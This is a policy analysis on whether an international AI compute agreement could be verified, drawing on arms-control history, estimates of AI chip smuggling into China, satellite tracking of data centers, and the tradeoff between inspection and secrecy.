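Flyorov was right, but he could learn little from the silence about where the work was happening or how far it had progressed. Moscow also had another warning, because Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about a possible bomb. His method also depended on researchers publishing openly and then stopping. Many AI companies already keep their best methods private, so their silence would reveal much less.

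Nobody noticed a comparable silence when GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography. It lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible, and Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson had found practical methods by 1974. Academics in the United States published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977, apparently unaware of the British work. GCHQ disclosed its discovery in 1997.

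A few mathematicians made a major discovery with almost no equipment, and their employer kept it secret for 27 years. The case shows that hardware checks would be useless against research that needs no unusual hardware. It can't show how well a verification system would have performed, because no treaty banned the work and no inspector was looking for it. Testing a new AI training method usually takes at least some chips, although Barnett found that it sometimes takes very few.

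### Three inspections or seven

Before inspections can begin, negotiators sometimes have to decide how much uncertainty they will accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some events would need on-site inspection. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

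Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not the results of technical calculations. Moscow also had to weigh the risk that inspectors would spy. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but left out underground tests, which would have required the most intrusive checks.

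A simple model shows what the argument was about. If N suspicious events occur in a year and inspectors choose k of them at random, the chance that they visit the site of a single illegal test is

P(visit) = k ÷ N

Suppose that one of 100 suspicious events (an invented number) was an illegal test and that inspectors chose which events to visit at random. They would have a 3 percent chance of visiting the test with three inspections and a 7 percent chance with seven. If ten of the events were illegal tests, the chance of visiting at least one would be 27 percent with three inspections and 53 percent with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, if they could recognize a test when they arrived.

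Better instruments can replace some inspections. If they cut the number of suspicious events from 100 to 20, three inspections would give a 15 percent chance of catching a single test, more than twice the chance that seven inspections gave with 100 events. Similarly, if sensors on AI chips raised fewer false alarms, each permitted visit would be more likely to catch a violation, and negotiators might be able to settle for fewer visits.

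Later test bans relied more on sensors than on site visits. Baker describes an international network of about 300 stations that detect signs of nuclear explosions, and reports no clear violations of these treaties. But unlike a training run, a test explosion produces signals that sensors can detect from far away.

### How far the record can be trusted

The table compares the main cases in which one government wanted to know what another was doing.

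| Case | What others wanted to verify | Access | What they missed | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF missiles | Number of banned missiles | Listed sites | 72 SS-23s | 1990, about five years after their transfer |
| Russia's 9M729 | Range of a new missile | No inspections after 2001 | Possibly the first few years of development | US concerns by 2008 |
| START | Deployed missiles and bombers | 28 short-notice visits a year | No known breach of central limits | Not applicable |
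| North Korea | Past plutonium production | Declared sites; two others refused | Amount and location of undeclared plutonium | Mismatch found within months |
| South Africa | Past uranium production | Broad, with government help | Nothing known | Not applicable |
| Iraq before 1991 | Absence of a bomb program | Declared material | A large secret program | 1991, after a war |
| Iran since 2025 | Enriched uranium | None at bombed sites | Current state of 440.9 kg | Unresolved |
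| Soviet biological weapons | Purpose of biological work | None | Scale of the program | Mostly 1989 to 1992 |
| Iraq in 2003 | Whether banned weapons existed | Broad, for a few months | Nothing known; intelligence agencies raised a false alarm | After the invasion |

Inspectors did best at checking declared objects and materials. They were much worse at finding undeclared ones, even those as large as a missile or a reactor. Defectors, foreign intelligence or a change of government usually led to their discovery. This supports creating a complete register of chips, but not the idea that physical objects are easy to find without one.

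The record is also too small to give a reliable success rate. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest nuclear systems, all of which the systems detected. If a system detects each violation independently with probability p, the chance that it detects all of n violations is

P(all detected) = pⁿ

A system that catches only 37 percent of violations would still have a 5 percent chance of catching three out of three. Three successes out of three are therefore encouraging, but they don't rule out a system that misses most violations.

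The count leaves out successful concealment, so every system may look better than it is. This bias is probably larger for research than for hardware. An abandoned missile or enrichment plant can turn up years later, but a secret idea may leave no trace, or someone else may rediscover it and get the credit. GCHQ's discovery is public only because the British government chose to reveal it.

The cases don't isolate the effect of the target either. Governments accepted inspections of missiles and uranium partly because these were practical to inspect, so inspectors also tended to get better access to the easier targets. Results differed widely between North Korea and South Africa even though the target was nearly the same. Iraq comes closest to a comparison of different targets under similar conditions. Its biological program, which had a smaller physical footprint than its nuclear program, took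 about four years longer to expose. That is some evidence that hardware is easier to verify than research, but it comes from one defeated country where inspectors had unusually strong powers.

Delays that were tolerable in these cases might be too long for AI. The United States noticed the 9M729 perhaps three years after its development began and still had years before Russia deployed it. Ten thousand H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month, so if inspectors took three years to notice the run, the developer would have copied the model long before.

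## How well has computing hardware been tracked so far?

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a year later, and in April 2025 extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with them. These controls are the closest real test of whether governments can keep track of AI hardware. They differ from a treaty in that China never agreed to them, reselling the restricted chips inside China is legal, and American officials have no general right to search Chinese data centers.

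### Chips that reached China anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the same quantity from both ends. For the supply end, it collected cases from indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then allowed for false allegations and undetected smuggling, roughly as

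smuggled chips ≈ chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 percent, partly because investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud at similar rates. It considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible (a note to the report says 60). If 100,000 chips in known cases had reached China, a detection rate of 10 percent would imply a total of a million smuggled chips, and a rate of 80 percent would imply 125,000. The supply-side estimate of smuggled compute is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

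For the other end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gives 700,000 H100-equivalents. Both inputs are very uncertain. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, each typically selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

The two results are close, but they share some evidence and may count some of the same chips. Other published estimates aren't fully independent either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI also borrowed from the CNAS model. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from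 240,000 to 312,000 when a single criminal case became public.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it doesn't prove smuggling caused it.

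Nvidia said in 2025 that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. But by September 2026, CSET considered it "indisputable" that chips were being diverted to unauthorized countries, including China.

### Prosecutions and a missing inventory

Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the volume in Epoch AI's list. In the larger one, the US Justice Department indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, though other passages suggest that at least half of the total did. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the allegations became public.

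An indictment is only an accusation, and when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, courts had not yet tested most of the allegations behind it. Hao Global's case ended in a plea deal, but the 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China in that case make up less than 1 percent of the volume in the list.

The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had cataloged about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of them went to China.

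Here a supplier and some journalists did for one company the same subtraction that Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to do for the whole world. They found a large discrepancy, but no agreement obliged the company or a government to explain it. Under a treaty with a registry, a shortfall of 50,000 chips would be grounds for an immediate inspection.

The export controls have tracked chips poorly. The top and bottom of the 90 percent range differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 130 clusters of 10,000 H100s. But the controls were not designed to produce a full count. No one had to register chips after sale, and China had no duty to report them. A treaty that made both governments accountable for missing chips should produce a much narrower range.

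A government evading a treaty could also be more capable than smugglers. Smugglers have to find customers, which is how New York Times reporters found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips. A government hiding chips for its own use would not need to advertise.

### How much compute does China have?

Counts of China's total compute appear to disagree wildly. Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things.

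ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria added up every source of chips and estimated that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.8 million of these are inside China: about 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling, and 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers. Chinese companies rent another million or so in other countries.

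A colleague, Nick Corvino, worked independently from the demand side in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. Corvino estimated how much computation China's chatbots, businesses, surveillance systems and training runs need, and concluded that the country must have at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. Some chips are always idle, in transit or awaiting installation, so Corvino divided this by the share of all chips in use at a given moment:

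558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The match with Zakaria's figure depends on the 20 percent, which is an informed guess. If the share in use were 10 percent, China would have 5.6 million H100-equivalents, and at 30 percent it would have 1.9 million. China's industry ministry reported that 71.4 percent of the country's computing capacity was in use in mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026). Putting that rate into Corvino's formula would give fewer than 800,000, well below any other estimate, so the two rates probably measure different things.

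*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), projected a much higher number, 4.6 million accelerators by the end of 2025. This figure counts chips without adjusting for their speed. It includes 1.9 million H20s and similar models, and an H20 equals only about 0.15 of an H100 by the usual measure. At the average conversion rates in Zakaria's data, the 4.6 million chips come to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, compared with Zakaria's count of about 1.1 million for the same kinds of chips. The remaining gap arises because CSIS expected more chips, including 1.9 million from Huawei where Zakaria counts 1.25 million.

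The H100-equivalent is a debatable unit because it measures arithmetic speed, while inference (running a finished model) also depends heavily on memory. ChinaTalk notes that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference. Inspectors who wanted to limit training and inference separately might need a conversion rate for each.

China's official total is in EFLOPS, each equal to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Gao (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, reports a government figure of 1,590 EFLOPS of AI computing at the end of 2025, measured with 16-bit numbers. At the 16-bit rate given earlier for an H100, that is

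1,590 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents

Dividing by the H100's 8-bit rate by mistake would halve the answer.

| Count | Figure | In H100-equivalents | Smuggled chips? | Chips rented abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, supply | 2.8 million H100-equivalents | 2.8 million | Yes | Yes |
| ChinaTalk, demand | 2.8 million H100-equivalents | 2.8 million | Not separated | Not separated |
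| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | 660,000 smuggled, about a third of the total | About 2 million | Yes | No |
| CSIS, projected for end of 2025 | 4.6 million chips | About 1.9 million | No | No |
| Chinese government, end of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS (16-bit) | About 1.6 million | Unclear | Unclear |

Once converted, the counts that exclude foreign rentals range from about 1.6 to 2 million. The official figure is a few hundred thousand below outside estimates of what is inside China, but that gap is much smaller than the uncertainty about smuggling alone, so it is not evidence that China is hiding data centers.

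Comparisons over time are equally easy to get wrong. China's total computing power at the end of 2024 was 280 EFLOPS, measured with 32-bit numbers, according to the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025). AI accounted for 90 of those, according to the Fujian provincial government (2025). The AI figure reported a year later was 1,590 EFLOPS, almost 18 times as high, but part of the increase presumably comes from the switch to 16-bit numbers.

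The estimates also go out of date quickly. Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, report China's official total as 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up from 2,185 three months earlier. If both figures measure 16-bit performance, China added about 410,000 H100-equivalents that quarter.

The South China Morning Post's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports a more extreme comparison. It explains that China's official total counts simpler calculations than the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that their owners enter voluntarily. A treaty would have to specify the number format, the date and how to treat rented chips before inspectors could consider any gap suspicious.

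### What satellites and public records reveal

Open-source researchers have done better at finding large data centers. Epoch AI's tracking project started with 13 of the largest American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and had reached 86 by September 2026. The project's *Methodology* estimates that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

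The team usually starts with news reports, company announcements or permits, then looks for the site in satellite images. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, the team searched images of the county and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Large cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories.

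The researchers then work out how much power the computers can use from the amount of heat the cooling equipment can remove:

power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Researchers divide that power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the surrounding equipment, to estimate the number of chips. They often don't know the type of chip, so they infer it from what the owner was buying at the time.

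Power estimates based on images can be quite accurate. At a Google building in Nebraska, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit stated. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, that means roughly 71 to 140 megawatts, a spread equal to the power draw of about 50,000 H100s. The images are therefore useful for finding large sites, but they could not show whether an owner had removed a few thousand chips.

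The estimates also require judgment. When the team mistook the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for a different type, its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious external cooling but can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much outsiders can learn about a site in China. Workers began clearing land in Inner Mongolia in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, judging by signs of moving fans on its cooling towers, and two more followed in 2026. By August the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the site's capacity at 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

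Outsiders could thus have had about 20 months' warning before any of Horinger's chips started running. But the site was not secret, since construction followed an official ceremony and local authorities publish updates on its progress. The project's other examples also don't show what happens when an owner tries hard to avoid notice.

For the same reason, the 46 percent is not a detection rate. The project prioritizes big sites and mostly excludes those that opened before 2024, so much of the remaining capacity is outside its scope. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses obscure sites, and that many data centers below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. A state's intelligence agencies would have better images and other sources, but CSIS still thinks the United States might discover major Chinese technological advances one to two years late.

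The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring future AI agreements. Epoch AI's results support that modest role. A small team using commercial images and public records can check a government's declaration of its large data centers, which should make it risky to leave one out.

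### Known chips, unknown users

Epoch AI often can't tell who is using a data center it has located and measured, because AI developers' deals to rent chips from cloud companies rarely reveal which sites they cover.

Rented chips are the least certain part of ChinaTalk's count, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say. Zakaria also doubted that Chinese developers could use these chips for large training runs, because of delays in communicating over long distances. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance had been training their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tencent had made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, equal to about 37,500 H100s.

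These arrangements were legal because export controls applied to shipping chips to China, and these chips never went there. The US Commerce Department changed this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a license if they are used in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), says the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries.

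It is too early to know how well the rule works. Enforcing it will depend on data center operators knowing who controls their customers, which an inventory of chips cannot show. If the rule succeeds, China's access to compute could fall by hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents even though the chips stay where they are.

An AI agreement would have a similar problem if it limited the compute available to each company or country. A developer could stay within its limit at home and rent more compute abroad, possibly from a country outside the agreement. Location checks would not expose this, but customer records or workload checks at the foreign site might. A limit on each data center would depend much less on who the customer was.

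### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Unlike the export controls, China's ban on cryptocurrency mining tested how well a government can shut down computing on its own territory. Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles for a reward. Chinese authorities began a nationwide crackdown in May 2021 and formally banned mining that September.

The best-known evidence on what happened next comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. In its data, China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell from over 40 percent in May 2021 to zero in July and August, then jumped to about 22 percent in September. It was still about 21 percent in January 2022, second only to the United States.

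Such a sudden recovery is hard to believe. The Cambridge group got its data from mining pools, whose members combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pools located members by internet address, which miners can disguise, and the Cambridge group thought many had probably done so and kept working throughout. The participating pools handled only a minority of the world's mining, so their members may not have been typical. The true share might have been well above zero in July and well below 22 percent in September.

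Bitcoin's public records show roughly how much computing all its miners are doing, wherever they are, and that total fell by about half between May and July 2021. Chinese authorities clearly got a great many machines switched off within weeks, at least until their owners could move them abroad. More doubtful evidence suggests that a substantial amount of mining in China survived or resumed, despite the government's control of the police and the electricity grid.

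Miners are easier to detect than a hidden AI project in one respect, because they have to submit their results to the Bitcoin network to get paid, while a secret training run need not send its results to anyone. But mining machines can work in small, scattered groups with slow internet connections, whereas a large training run needs many chips that exchange data quickly. So the survival of small mining operations is better evidence that a state would struggle to find every small cluster than that it would miss a large one.

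## Would states accept the inspections this requires?

The United States has tried to track its exported chips without the right to search Chinese data centers. A treaty could create that right, but governments have often refused inspections that would probably have worked. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that giving inspectors enough access to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement can also expose the state's weaknesses.

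### When proving compliance is dangerous

Countries spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, and rivals should often gain by agreeing to spend less. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each expects the other to cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can end the secrecy by letting inspectors in. Inspectors who could go anywhere at any time would notice cheating at once, so neither side would need to trust the other.

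The trouble is that such inspectors would notice many other things too. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but it can't reveal so much that the other side would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal that relies on inspections is possible only if

detection rate needed to deter cheating ≤ highest detection rate the inspected state can safely allow

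The rate needed depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, the model's condition for compliance is roughly

[s + d × (1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, d is the chance that monitors detect a round that has not succeeded, R is the reward for compliance that a cheater loses when exposed, G is the gain from the new weapons, and c is the cost of trying. Suppose s is 10 percent, R is 2 and c is 0.1. Monitors then need a detection rate of about 39 percent if G is 10 and about 94 percent if G is 20. To make the higher rate possible, the inspected state has to give inspectors much more access.

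In Iraq after 1991, Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but searching them would also have revealed how his guards protected him. The security office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programs was also in charge of his personal safety. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to sensitive sites, and senior American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, though by then Iraq had none. An AI agreement that treats a refused inspection as presumptive evidence of a violation, as some researchers suggest, could repeat that mistake.

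Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections partly because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies it had. The great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily follow the construction of something so large, but limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded after its negotiators redesigned the inspections. The United States first proposed access to any site at any time, then decided it could not accept such access to its own sites. Negotiators settled for less access, and the United States devised a sensor for the exit of a missile plant. The sensor showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the details of permitted ones.

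Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to be easier when both sides trust a third party to inspect, when states can see more from outside, and when societies are open. Openness can also cause resentment. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would cheat on an AI treaty, while American courts would make American companies obey it. If so, the United States needs inspections more than China does. It pressed the more secretive Soviet Union to accept inspections during the Cold War for much the same reason.

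### Why some technologies are harder to control

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why this tradeoff is worse for some technologies than for others. Almost all military technology has civilian uses, so they look at two more specific properties. "Distinguishability" is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, which affects how closely inspectors need to look. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets inspectors might discover.

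| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Few obstacles to agreement, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements with restricted inspections or none, as with aircraft and ships |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with little prospect of agreement, as with cyber weapons |

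Governments could tolerate close inspection of nuclear plants because inspectors there learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. This makes nuclear technology a better candidate for arms control than it looks, given that the same plant can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

Space technology moved into the dead zone during the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and militaries and companies were using satellites for many more purposes. When the superpowers discussed banning antisatellite weapons, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. American officials also thought inspecting satellites would reveal too much.

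Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies, dividing some into periods because their uses changed. They judged that 23 of the resulting 29 cases strongly supported their theory, one moderately supported it, and five were neutral. They classified the technologies and judged the results themselves, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test would be. The only treaty in the dead zone covers biological weapons, and it has no verification system.

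They also place AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Signs of military use may be buried in a system's code, and AI will be part of so many other systems that even a limited disclosure could expose some of them. They suggest that governments regulate how states use AI rather than which AI they have, although states could then respond only after the harm was done.

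This forecast is about military uses of AI, and the theory is less informative about chips. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data. They expect that most of the technologies they excluded would be hard to distinguish and widely used, but they think states had little to gain from limiting them. Daley applies the theory to large computing clusters and finds that they fall between missile silos and biotechnology. Like a silo, a cluster is a large industrial site that outsiders can see. But the same machines may do commercial, scientific and military work, much as one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

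### A warning instead of a limit

Daley considers a more modest agreement than a ban or a cap. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above an agreed size and let the other monitor it. They could still train models as large as they liked. Both would face fewer surprises and have less need for an expensive emergency effort to catch up with a rival's secret project.

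Under this arrangement, laboratories, cloud companies and other operators of large clusters would have to keep records that are hard to alter without being noticed. A jointly run technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and request access if something looked wrong. Other countries that host chips would eventually have to cooperate too.

Even this bargain depends on what the two governments expect from AI. If neither thinks a small lead will last, both may value the warning. A country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to give its rival notice. Daley assumes that the two sides have enough common interest to make a deal, and does not try to prove it. They have at least been talking, since AI was among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence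 Around AI and Stability?*

### Daley's three warnings

First, the evidence that shows compliance also contains secrets. Monitors might study a site's chips, connections and network traffic to check the size of a training run. In doing so, they could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

Daley warns that better monitoring can mean better spying. Even a series of totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, hiring records and publications, they might also reveal its schedule for new models. An inspected country has to worry about what future AI could extract from data its rival stores today. This complicates Coe and Vaynman's hope that better sensing will make agreements easier, because the same analysis also makes inspections more revealing.

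The last warning is that governments decide politically how much verification is adequate, as in the 1963 dispute over test inspections. Opponents of a test ban could point to a real method of muffling underground explosions and make generous assumptions about how well it would work, while supporters could stress the difficulty of using it and the consequences of getting caught. Daley expects similar fights over compute thresholds, with opponents describing every hypothetical evasion as proof that verification is impossible.

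Fear of spying and doubt about compliance can make each other worse. A country that fears spying provides less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians and officials there use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make the first country more afraid of spying. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor can make agreement less likely.

Daley supports this claim with reasoning and Cold War history, since there is no AI agreement to study. The missile plant sensor is a partial counterexample because it provided more assurance than no inspections would have and exposed less than the earlier plan for unlimited access. A new instrument's effect probably depends on whether it gives inspectors an answer or a large body of data to search.

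Daley's main remedy, "filterability", is based on the same idea. Monitoring systems should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what they collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work for a whole agreement between rival states.

Daley also wants a panel that both sides trust to test alleged ways of cheating before negotiations get far. It would publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are, but keep the methods secret. That would make it harder for opponents to raise a new technical controversy whenever agreement seemed close.

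### The case that inspections could protect secrets

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, even though they deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can spread a large training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve quickly. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work in detail.

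Their plan relies on a neutral data center that the parties build, inspect and guard together. For each computation, hardware in a country's ordinary data centers would produce a cryptographic commitment, similar to the hashes described earlier. The owner would later load the underlying data into the neutral center. Software there would check that the data matched the commitment and that the computation followed the rules, and would release only the result of these checks. The inspecting side could keep its tests secret too.

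Some recent AI chips, including the H100, already have features that could produce such commitments. The other option is to put purpose-built devices in the network. Harack and colleagues think governments could get them designed, built and installed in as little as several months of focused work, partly because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing. The two sides could also make them together. Adding new features to AI chips would take several years, and inspectors cannot fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it.

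Their findings differ a great deal by type of agreement.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing AI chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate possible misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
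| Regulating computation in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Weapons are hard to inspect because they move around and armed forces don't want rivals to examine them. Harack and colleagues, who are optimistic mainly about data centers, largely agree with Vaynman and Volpe on this.

The team describes itself as "cautious optimists" in its summary, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025). It says that checks on less sensitive computations are already possible on a limited scale, but checking the most sensitive ones would require heavy investment in security. Companies have some commercial reasons to develop the technology, but the team doubts that they would reach the level of secrecy that states demand in arms control.

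A perfect version of this system would reveal only whether a computation followed the rules, which would remove the tradeoff for the contents of computations. Harack and colleagues accept that no real system will be perfect. The neutral data center also has the weakness of any third-party inspector, since each country must believe its rival cannot secretly get into it.

The plan requires both sides to inspect the hardware in all the relevant data centers and then monitor it continuously. Cryptography also can't hide where those data centers are, so a rival would learn the locations of the important machines and could target them in a war. Iran has raised this objection to nuclear inspections.

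### Inspecting machines and watching people

States can more easily limit what inspectors learn from machines than what they learn from people. An instrument can be limited to reporting a count, a serial number or a yes-or-no answer, but a researcher in an interview might reveal things unrelated to prohibited work. The risk would be especially high with researchers who have worked on both commercial and military AI, much as it was with Iraqi officials who knew about both weapons and Saddam Hussein's guards. Their government could supervise the interviews to protect its secrets, but inspectors would then have less reason to believe the answers.

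Harack and colleagues think governments could set up personnel checks comparatively quickly, but consider them less suitable as the main support for an agreement because they can be unreliable and create security problems. Personnel checks could still add to the evidence from hardware.

Governments and companies can negotiate how intrusive chip inspections are, but researchers may have little say over how closely inspectors watch them. A treaty that gave inspectors broad powers over people would need to protect each country's citizens against the risk of repression described earlier, as well as protect its military secrets.

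Chip inspections would intrude on private life too if algorithms eventually improved so much that inspectors had to monitor home computers. Workload checks could also become more like research checks if automated tests gave unclear results and inspectors had to read a laboratory's code.

Military sites are a problem for both kinds of inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants. According to Coe and Vaynman, it provided no monitoring of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets, so Iran might have rejected a deal that required it. Incomplete monitoring may still have been enough to make the deal worthwhile.

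An AI agreement could exempt military data centers only if they were too small for a large training run. Harack and colleagues advise governments not to put AI facilities beside sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can later visit the facilities without seeing the equipment. They also want researchers to explore data centers built in shipping containers, which inspectors could check and then keep monitoring after an army moved them to a secret location.

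### The price of switching chips off

If governments could not agree on how to monitor running chips, they could shut them down instead, which would reveal much less than studying the chips' work. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could probably have verified the ban without inspections, but every country would have lost its cars and trucks.

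Switching off chips would also be expensive. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the rental prices used earlier, leaving 100,000 H100s idle for 30 days would waste about $110 million to $220 million of computing time. Idling the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would cost about $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion a day. These figures leave out the savings on electricity and the losses to people and businesses that depend on AI services. American companies own most of the chips, so they would bear most of the direct cost.

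Governments might accept a shutdown at a few disputed sites, or during an emergency, long before they would accept one across a whole industry.

Political willingness can also change faster than technology. Leadership changes and social unrest can create uncertainty that makes arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's book (*Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, 2026). *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) recommends doing the technical work in advance, even while a political opportunity seems unlikely. Scientists spent two decades developing monitoring methods for the nuclear test ban, and Daley thinks AI is moving too quickly for negotiators to wait that long.
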